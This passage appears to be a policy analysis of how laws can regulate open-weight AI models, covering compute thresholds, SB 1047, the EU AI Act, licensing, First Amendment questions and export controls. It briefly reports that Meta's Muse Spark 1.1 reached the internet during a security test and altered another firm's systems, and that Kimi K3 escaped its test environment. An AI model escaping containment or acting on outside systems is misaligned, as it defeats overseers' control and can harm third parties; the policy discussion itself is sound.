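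Llama 3 405B is a good test for both sides. Meta said that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule above gives roughly $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A capability test in July 2024 would have missed the later reasoning ability, whereas the EU's compute line, though not the American one, would have covered the model from the start. This supports the second commenter. But the best open reasoning model at the time of the exchange was DeepSeek's R1. For the model underneath R1, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Llama's compute and below the EU's line, so the line would not have covered the better reasoning model.

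Later discoveries are a problem for a compute threshold too, because whoever sets it has to guess what people will eventually be able to do with a given amount of training. A perplexity threshold might have worked better for R1, because perplexity reflects how well the training worked rather than how much there was. However, nobody has shown what level of perplexity would be dangerous, and the measurement depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. A developer could also publish only a version fine-tuned for conversation, which may predict ordinary text worse than the model it came from.

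The capability line has a different weakness, which neither commenter raised. Full autonomous replication matters mostly for loss of control. A model might help a person make a weapon long before it could survive on its own, so a law with only this line would do little about misuse. His point about Llama 3 is also narrower than it looks, because although a law can't recall old models, it can still cover new ones that go further. It can't usefully restrict models that offer no more, now or later, than the ones people already have.

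A legislature could keep the capability line and add a safety margin. Evaluators would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, connect it to the best available tools, and set the legal line somewhat below the level they fear. They could estimate the margin by applying today's methods to open weights published two years ago and measuring how much the scores have risen since release. This estimate would not account for an unusually large advance in those methods, but it would be better than a guess.

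Rules on derivative models do little about this kind of gain. Under the Commission's guidelines, as CADE reports, someone who modifies a model may become its legal provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a person fine-tunes Llama 3 405B on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each and goes through them five times. That takes about

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

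One third of the original compute is about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much. The American laws add a developer's own later fine-tuning to its total. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, which seems to leave out someone who modifies another developer's model with little compute.

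### When a fixed line catches ordinary models

A compute threshold can also become too strict. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. The lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP already covers far more models. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met it and another 126 that might, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

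The American threshold will have the same problem a few years later. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean the number of covered models nearly doubles each year.

Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold can cover more harmless models while missing smaller dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would exclude some of the harmless models, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

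California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, so a model may drop out because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before. This is a concern for open weights because the best open models are usually a little behind the frontier. The legislators partly acknowledged the problem in SB 53's findings, where they accepted that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

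Who can change the threshold also matters. The Commission can amend the EU's thresholds through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, while California's department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An internal Commission note, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), put a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria would help the Commission designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold, so for open models they may be more urgent than the review.

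A sensible design would use compute only to decide which models to assess, and a capability test to decide which ones the main duties cover. Developers would know in advance whether to expect an assessment, and harmless models could be cleared quickly. The regulator would also need the power to assess a small model that looked dangerous. The EU's rules come closest to this design, though they depend on a regulator with enough skilled staff to do the tests.

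### Kimi K3 as a worked example

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful case because the British and American governments have tested it, although the company has since released a newer open model. "Unknown" in the table means the figure was not confirmed for this report, though Moonshot may have published it.

| Test | Value for Kimi K3 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, EU line | Perhaps $1.5$ to $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Estimated | Probably covered |
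| Training compute, US state line | Same | Estimated | Probably not covered |
| Parameter count | 2.8 trillion | Published | Covered by almost any size limit |
| Benchmark rank | Ahead of GLM-5.2 but behind the best closed models in a July 2026 cyber test | Published, for cyber only | Covered if the law ranks open models separately |
| Tested dangerous capability | Completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts | Published, for cyber only | Depends on the line |
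| Developer's revenue | Unknown | Unknown | Matters only above $10^{26}$ operations |
| Comparison with the best open model | Reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 | Published, for cyber only | Covered at release |
| EU open-source exemption | Licence and monetisation unknown | Unknown | Lost if the model poses systemic risk |

The compute estimate assumes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible figure, and that the model uses between 3 and 9 per cent of its parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, or about 9 per cent. With 30 trillion tokens, Kimi K3 exceeds the EU's threshold if it uses more than 2 per cent of its parameters for each token, and exceeds the American threshold only if it uses more than about 20 per cent. With 10 trillion tokens and 3 per cent of its parameters in use, it would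 fall below both.

If the estimate is right, the EU presumes that Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of mid-2026, poses systemic risk, while the three American states impose nothing on its developer, Moonshot, however much money it makes. A law based on capability would cover Kimi K3 if it required a model to complete the simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, but not if it required success in half of them. The July test does not show whether the model would meet a biology threshold.

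Moonshot could settle the compute question by publishing its model's active parameter count and total training compute. Until a developer publishes these figures, a regulator that downloads the model and counts its weights may still not know whether the law applies.

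## Restricting or conditioning the release of weights

Nearly every useful requirement that a law can place on an open model's developer applies before the weights are public, because the developer can't recall them afterward. Legislators have five main instruments for this stage.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | A covered model is almost ready for release | The developer, unless the law sets a pass mark | Test results, perhaps checked by an auditor | A fine for not testing, but often nothing for a bad result |
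| Licence to publish | The developer applies to release the weights | A government agency, subject to the courts | The developer's safety case and the agency's own tests | No release until the developer fixes the fault |
| Staged release | Each move to a wider group of users | The developer or an agency | Experience with the previous group | Access stays as it is or shrinks |
| Liability | Somebody suffers harm | A court | Proof of the harm, its cause and usually the developer's carelessness | Damages |
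| Prohibition | The model falls into a banned class | The legislature, by defining the class | Proof that the model belongs to the class | Fines or prison for releasing it |

### How each instrument can fail

A duty to test does little by itself if the developer can publish the model after a bad result. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release, but neither country's law made the release depend on what they found. Testers should examine the model both with its refusals intact and with them removed, because careless operators will run it as released and malicious operators will use a version without refusals.

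Under a licensing scheme, somebody other than the developer decides whether a model's weights may be released. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and compare it with the way American agencies approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A medicine goes through laboratory work, human trials and an official review, and the regulator keeps watching for side effects after it goes on sale. The comparison fails at that last stage because a regulator can order a medicine off the shelves, but nobody can recover published weights. The agency therefore has to make the right decision the first time. Mark and Scher also think that an American agency would need a new law from Congress to run such a scheme, and that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

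Staged release lets a developer learn from a small group of users before giving a larger group access. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions over nine months, the smallest first. With a model today, the developer would more likely start by offering access through its own servers, then give the weights to a few vetted researchers. A comment quoted in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* proposes that developers publish weights only after a closed stage has run long enough without substantial harm.

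Small trials reveal little about rare dangerous users. If one user in 100,000 would attempt something catastrophic, a trial with 10,000 users has a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Vetting also makes the trial group less like the public. Even sharing weights with a limited group risks a leak. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

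Liability is supposed to make developers careful by threatening them with damages, so the state doesn't have to judge a model in advance. But a company can't pay more than it owns. To take invented figures, suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so that its average cost to society is $100 million. A developer worth $2 billion expects to lose only $2 million. A precaution that costs $10 million and halves the risk would save society $50 million on average but save the developer only $1 million, so a developer that cared only about profit wouldn't take it. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, if any insurer would sell the policy. Victims would also have to prove which model the criminal used.

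Banning the release of weights is the simplest option because no official has to assess each developer's precautions. Its success depends entirely on how well the legislature defines the banned class of models, so any flaw in the coverage threshold is also a flaw in the ban. Mistakes would do less harm if the ban were temporary. For instance, a law could delay the open release of a model with a dangerous ability until six months after a closed model first shows that ability, which would guarantee defenders that time to prepare.

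### The American decision to monitor

The US government considered restrictions in 2024 and decided to wait. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful open models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, wrote a report in response. The agency received more than 330 public comments, according to the law firm Fenwick's analysis, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*.

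NTIA compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring open models while building up the government's capacity to act, and accepting or even subsidising openness. Restriction might make it harder for a non-expert to design a biological weapon, particularly if it applied to models trained on biological data. The drawbacks NTIA listed were the loss of outside research into how models work, including safety research, and the chance that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules. If those countries also kept publishing weights, the danger would remain whatever the United States did. Restricting only a narrow class of models would have smaller drawbacks but could miss models that cause harm. Even in 2024, the models that people used to make synthetic child sexual abuse material had far fewer than the 10 billion parameters that NTIA gives as the lower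 limit for the class it was studying.

The report recommended the middle course. Fenwick summarises the advice as collecting evidence, evaluating it and then acting on it, with restrictions still possible later. NTIA thought monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and develop tests, but admitted that it would be expensive and could achieve little if done badly.

This was reasonable advice given how little evidence there was in 2024, but its last step is weak. Open models follow closed ones within months, so a monitoring agency that must wait for a new law before acting can only publish warnings. Özcan and colleagues also note that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

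### What SB 1047 said

California's legislature went much further in August 2024, when it passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). The bill would have applied to models that cost more than 100 million dollars and took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The enrolled text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has a narrower shutdown requirement than many people remember, but is broader in other respects. They recall it as requiring a switch that could turn off every copy of an open model.

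| Duty | Words of the bill | Copies it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | "controlled by a developer" | Only those the developer controls |
| Protect against tampering before training begins | "unsafe post-training modifications" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls |
| Add safeguards before release | "the covered model and covered model derivatives" | All |
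| Make the model's actions traceable to it | "to the extent reasonably possible" | All |
| Withhold a dangerous model | "unreasonable risk" | All |

The shutdown duty would probably not have applied to a copy on a stranger's computer, since such a copy is not obviously under the developer's control. Fenwick still considered the boundary unclear for publicly released models. For example, a developer's lawyers might have worried about a copy that the developer could delete from a hosting site.

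The duty to protect against tampering was harder to interpret. People download open models to modify them, and the developer can't tell who will make dangerous changes. The bill defined post-training modification to include fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools, and removing its safeguards.

The safeguard and withholding duties mattered more because they applied whether or not the developer controlled the model. Before release, the developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" so that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It could not release the model at all "if there is an unreasonable risk that the covered model or covered model derivative" would do so. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks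 on critical infrastructure. Because anyone could remove a safeguard trained into the weights, a developer had to predict what strangers would do with the model for years after release.

The definition of a derivative was also odd. It covered unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had taken up to $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and had cost more than 10 million dollars. At $10^{18}$ operations per dollar, that means fine-tuning worth between 10 and 30 million dollars. Someone who spent more would have produced a new covered model and become its developer. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for 200 dollars to remove the refusals would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, although this is the change that matters most for misuse. The original developer might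 still have been responsible, since it had to test for the risks of such modifications, and a court might have held that its release materially enabled the harm. But the drafting left it unclear how the law would treat the most predictable kind of tampering.

Supporters of the bill could fairly reply that it required developers to take reasonable care, not to succeed in preventing harm. A court would have judged that care by considering the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. A developer that had filtered its training data and tested the model with the refusals removed would have had a decent defence, but it could not have known in advance whether the defence would work. The bill also voided any contract term that passed the liability on to users. In addition to damages, the state could have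 sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, 10 per cent would have been about 10 million dollars.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message doesn't mention open models, so the veto didn't settle whether a legislature should hold developers responsible for altered copies.

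### Duties in Europe and the American states

The EU regulates open models with systemic risk but does not require developers to get permission before publishing them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware against theft. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, as seems likely, these duties apply to Moonshot in Europe as they would to the developer of a closed model.

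A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users because open models are difficult to monitor after release. Its security commitments require developers to guard weights against theft only until they publish or delete them. Mistral, a French company known for open models, had reportedly agreed to follow the code.

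The EU's approach avoids most of the impossible demands, but its enforcement powers do not affect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It doesn't ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut down their models. The plan has to explain how the company protects its "unreleased" weights, so the duty doesn't cover weights that are already public, which a developer couldn't protect. The penalty is at most one million dollars per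 violation. New York and Illinois have also chosen to require published plans and incident reports, and none of the three states makes developers get permission before publishing weights.

These laws are much easier to obey than SB 1047 would have been, and the public will probably learn more from them about how developers decide what to release. But a developer could honestly report that its open model helps people build weapons, publish the weights the same day and still comply with the disclosure rules, as long as its own plan allowed the release. The developer might still face penalties later under other laws.

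### The American review and open weights

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in model releases without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports. Two weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, also uses the language of licensing. It wants Congress to set a clear process that lets the government restrict a model temporarily but requires it to disclose the restriction. Developers could challenge the decision in court, and Congress could overrule it.

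A voluntary safety review followed. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that little was known about the review, except that it apparently left out open-weight models. He attributes this omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to stop the government from restricting Chinese open models. In an open letter published the same month, Microsoft (2026) made an argument that was current at the time, describing open weights as part of the foundation for American leadership in AI. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign went too far by also winning them an exemption from safety checks.

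MacCarthy's main argument is that it would be inconsistent to exempt a model from tests because its developer plans to publish the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because the company running the test made a mistake, and it altered another firm's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which such an exemption would excuse from the tests that 1.1 faced. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's site.

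Reviewers can measure what an open model does without its safeguards, so the government can learn how much damage a malicious operator could do. This answers the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies instead that people can do the same to closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is only partly convincing, because a company can stop a customer from fine-tuning its closed model, and distillation produces a separate and usually weaker model.

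The events of June are another reason to include open models. Anthropic could obey the order because it controlled every copy its customers were using. The developer of an open model could not have done the same, and the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) warned that action after a release won't always succeed, particularly with open-source models. Exempting open weights therefore removes the check before release from the models for which a check after release is least effective.

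A review also needs consequences for models that fail it, and MacCarthy wants a mandatory programme that would ban them. Developers would then in effect need a licence to publish, which in the United States raises a constitutional question that has mostly not arisen under the voluntary review so far.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, the government needs a strong justification for stopping it; otherwise, it can regulate weights much as it regulates other dangerous products. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

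Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued after the State Department refused him permission to publish the program and the paper describing it. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. The opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999) treated the export rules as a form of licensing before publication. According to a summary of the ruling, the court held that encryption software is protected expression when it is in source code (the form in which people write programs) and cryptographers use it as they normally do. RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes the judge comparing this use to the way mathematicians use equations.

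The ruling lost its status as precedent on 30 September 1999, when the court withdrew the opinion and voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The parties settled before the rehearing, and Bernstein could post his work (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts have often cited the opinion anyway.

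*Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 Sixth Circuit decision that also concerned encryption exports, is still in force in four states, including Ohio and Michigan. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added, in a passage that Mark and Scher quote, that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs had some protection but upheld an order against distributing the program.

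All three rulings were about source code, and weights are quite different. Rozenshtein compares a short program for creating a toy model with the list of numbers that training produces. A person with basic knowledge of the programming language can read the program, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, like object code, which is the ones and zeros that a computer converts source code into before running it. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code is protected. Mark and Scher reach much the same conclusion about weights, but they overstate the ruling when they say the panel refused to protect object code.

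The Abundance Institute disagreed in a comment to NTIA. It accepted the comparison with object code but argued that people who want to publish weights have a protected interest in doing so. Rozenshtein also considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which may deserve protection even if nobody can read them. He answers that people mostly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

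Soon after *Junger*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr raised a further problem with the claim that code is protected whenever it conveys information. Handing someone a padlock is a good way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. By the same reasoning, the fact that a researcher can learn a lot from a set of weights doesn't make the weights a statement by anybody.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, in which case the act itself would convey a message. Second, a restriction might prevent people from using models at all, which could violate users' rights as a ban on selling a video game would. He considers the second danger small as long as hundreds of millions of people can use closed models. His reasoning is weaker for researchers and for firms with confidential data, who may need weights on their own machines.

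His argument that weights are not speech seems stronger than the arguments against it, but it is a prediction about how courts will rule. In October 2026, Vagle still called the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. According to Mark and Scher, the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech or on the status of text that language models write.

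### Prior restraint and its safeguards

If a court did treat the publication of weights as speech, a rule that blocked publication in advance would be a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. The first, a classic prior restraint, forbids a particular publication, and the government has to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district judge to block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

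An administrative prior restraint requires a licence before publication. Courts are readier to accept one if the process protects the applicant, and Mark and Scher take four safeguards from earlier cases:

- The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

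Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because adding them at the start is much less disruptive than having a court strike down the whole system several years later. The protections would also benefit developers in countries with no First Amendment.

The safeguards don't fit easily with approval regulation, though. A drug company has to prove that its medicine is safe, whereas a government that restrains speech has to prove that the restraint is necessary. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, its developer could release the weights under the speech rule but not under the drug rule. A law could split the burden of proof by requiring the developer to submit the weights and its own test results, and then requiring the agency to persuade a judge that this evidence justifies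 a refusal.

Deadlines create a similar problem. An agency that needs three months for its tests might get 30 days. If missing the deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will accidentally allow dangerous models to be released. If it counts as refusal, the agency can block harmless models indefinitely by not responding. The law could instead require an agency that needs more time to ask a court for it before the deadline, and the weights could not be released until the judge ruled. Courts would be more likely to accept such a pause if it were short.

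The strictness of the court's review would also depend on what the licence tests. A rule that singles out particular subjects or views is content-based and has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule only has to be substantially related to an important interest. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated network has a good chance of counting as neutral, because it measures what the model does. A court might apply the stricter standard to a test of whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the result depends on what the model's text is about.

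Mark and Scher think a well-designed rule on biological weapons could survive even then. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training two terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because the plaintiffs wanted to help particular groups on an official list, whereas an open developer publishes to everybody. Mark and Scher also expect courts to find loss of control more speculative than biological weapons, so a drafter who cares about both would be wise to give separate grounds for each.

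Duties to publish information raise a different question because they compel speech instead of preventing it. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that a state law on disclosing training data probably didn't violate the First Amendment. The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which has less protection, because they help customers choose between products (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). That was one trial court's preliminary view of one law. In June, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warned that state disclosure rules may still conflict with the First Amendment. A court might treat plans and test results for catastrophic risks differently, because they are less like ordinary consumer information than a list of data sources is.

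### A test for drafters

A drafter can check whether each clause of a proposal would still be effective after a third party modifies the model, and whether the developer could comply with it once the weights are public.

| Clause | After a stranger alters the model | Can an open developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as shipped | The results no longer describe it | Yes |
| Test it with safeguards removed and tools attached | The results still help, until people find better methods | Yes |
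| Obtain a licence to publish | A refusal works, but withdrawing a licence later does little | Yes |
| Release in stages | Works until the weights leave the developer's control | Yes |
| Pay for harm caused by careless release | Still applies if victims can trace the model | Yes, if courts judge the care taken at the time of release |
| Pay for all harm by any altered copy | Still applies if victims can trace the model | It can pay, up to its assets, but can't prevent the harm |
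| Shut down the developer's own copies | Leaves other copies running | Yes |
| Shut down every copy | Fails | No |
| Monitor every user | Fails | No |
| Report incidents the developer learns of | Works for the few it hears about | Yes |
| Don't publish models in a banned class | Works if nobody leaks the weights | Yes |

A clause that open developers can't obey is in effect a ban, because they can comply only by keeping the model closed. A legislature may have good reasons for a ban, but it should then state the ban explicitly and define which models it covers. Otherwise cautious companies will keep even harmless models closed, while reckless ones will release theirs anyway and hope to avoid a lawsuit.

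SB 1047's safeguard duty could have passed this test with fairly small changes. The bill could have required the developer to try to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a stated budget, say $100,000, and to withhold the weights if the fine-tuned model crossed a stated capability threshold. It could also have based the standard of care on the methods known on the day of release. The developer would then know what it had to do, and a model whose safety depended on refusals that fine-tuning could remove would fail. The threshold would still need a safety margin for methods discovered later.

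## Acting across borders: export controls, bans and enforcement

A government that restricts the release of weights can fine its own developers, but it has little power over foreign developers, whose weights its residents can still download. Governments have therefore tried to control what crosses their borders, including exported models, imported models, and the chips that foreign developers need for training.

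### Why export law fits published weights badly

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a listed item to a particular country or person. Officials consider who will receive the item and how they are likely to use it, and can refuse the licence or attach conditions. This works for a machine tool, which is shipped to one address. A developer that publishes weights can't tell officials who will receive them, and anyone who downloads them can distribute copies.

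American export law does not control published material. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that information counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. This exemption makes sense for textbooks, because requiring a licence to post a book that is already in libraries would benefit nobody. The result is odd for AI models, because a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in China, but not to publish them for every laboratory in the world to copy.

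According to the essay, every open-weight model automatically qualifies for this exemption. That may not be true of a model like Llama, whose licence excludes very large companies, but the exemption would certainly cover a model released under a standard open-source licence.

Removing the exemption wouldn't help much. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would probably be porous and ineffective, and might damage innovation and American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release, instead of trying to keep public information from particular people. The decision would then come before publication, when it is still possible to withhold the model.

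### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule controlled model weights directly, though most people remember it as a rule about chips. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review describes the controls on weights. The rule created a category for the weights of advanced closed models, meaning those trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

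The rule exempted published weights. Partly for this reason, *The Open Weight Paradox* considers the control largely symbolic. It adds that the compute threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had used. The rule was indeed no use against the misuse of open models. But FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that it also set security conditions for storing the most advanced models. Those conditions might have made it harder to steal closed weights from a foreign data centre, and stolen weights can end up on the open internet.

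Nobody found out whether these measures worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to BIS (2025), companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, 120 days after its publication. The administration left the rule's text in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress.

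For 18 months, then, a worldwide US control on closed model weights remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and officials could have started enforcing it without notice. BIS removed it with another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### The order to Anthropic

According to an article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not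 check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government issued the order in a letter it did not publish. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with additional safeguards. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

The order could work because access was hosted, which let Anthropic stop giving answers, add safeguards and then start again.

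The legal basis was weaker. A customer of a hosted model receives its answers but never holds the model, so it isn't obvious that anyone is exporting anything. A Just Security article on AI model outputs notes that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can get the same controlled information from a public service. That is a good reason to want such a power, but it doesn't show that existing law provides one.

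One day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promised customers access without borders. *Lawfare*'s article describes this as the market's reply. The timing was probably luck, since Z.ai can't have prepared the release overnight, but the sales pitch suited the news. A foreign firm that had just lost access to Fable could download a somewhat weaker model that neither the US government nor Z.ai could switch off.

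### Where export controls still have a hold

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A chokepoint is a stage that most people must pass through and that few parties control. The table applies this idea to the measures of 2025 and 2026.

| What the government controls | Who holds it | Example | Can the measure still work? |
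|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Chip makers and large data centres | US rule of November 2026 | Yes, for large training runs |
| Finished weights before publication | The developer | China's draft of October 2026 | Yes, if officials can refuse |
| Access to a hosted model | The developer or a cloud company | US order of June 2026 | Yes, while the weights stay private |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | The Diffusion Rule exempted them | Hardly |

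The American government can use export controls on chips against foreign developers, because most of them want American chips. It can't use export controls on model weights against a company such as Moonshot, because Moonshot's unpublished weights are not American exports. Only the Chinese government can easily stop Moonshot from publishing them.

### Keeping Chinese models out of the United States

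A country that can't stop a foreign release can try to stop people at home from using the model. American public bodies started with their own staff. In early 2025 the Navy and NASA told employees not to use DeepSeek, Texas banned it from state devices, and bureaus of the Commerce Department followed in March.

Bans on DeepSeek made the most sense for its app, which sends users' text to servers in China. An agency that runs the published weights on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek. It still risks hidden flaws in the model and hijacking by outsiders, as it would with any model from a source it doesn't trust.

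In the same period, members of Congress introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would have extended the staff bans across the federal government. A broader bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of AI technology from China, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Some readers took "imports" to include downloading a model's weights, which would have made many students and programmers criminals.

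The argument resumed in July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese open models to banning them all. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights. The *Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese models, which undercut their prices. Many of the letter's other supporters had business interests in open models, which left few participants in the debate without a financial stake.

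Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration would almost certainly add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods to a listed organisation. He said the purpose would be to protect investment in American frontier models, which is not a safety purpose. Listing a developer would make it harder for it to buy American technology, but wouldn't in itself ban Americans from downloading what it has already published.

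The most significant US decision since July has been the November rule, which restricts the chips that Chinese developers can use but does not restrict their published models.

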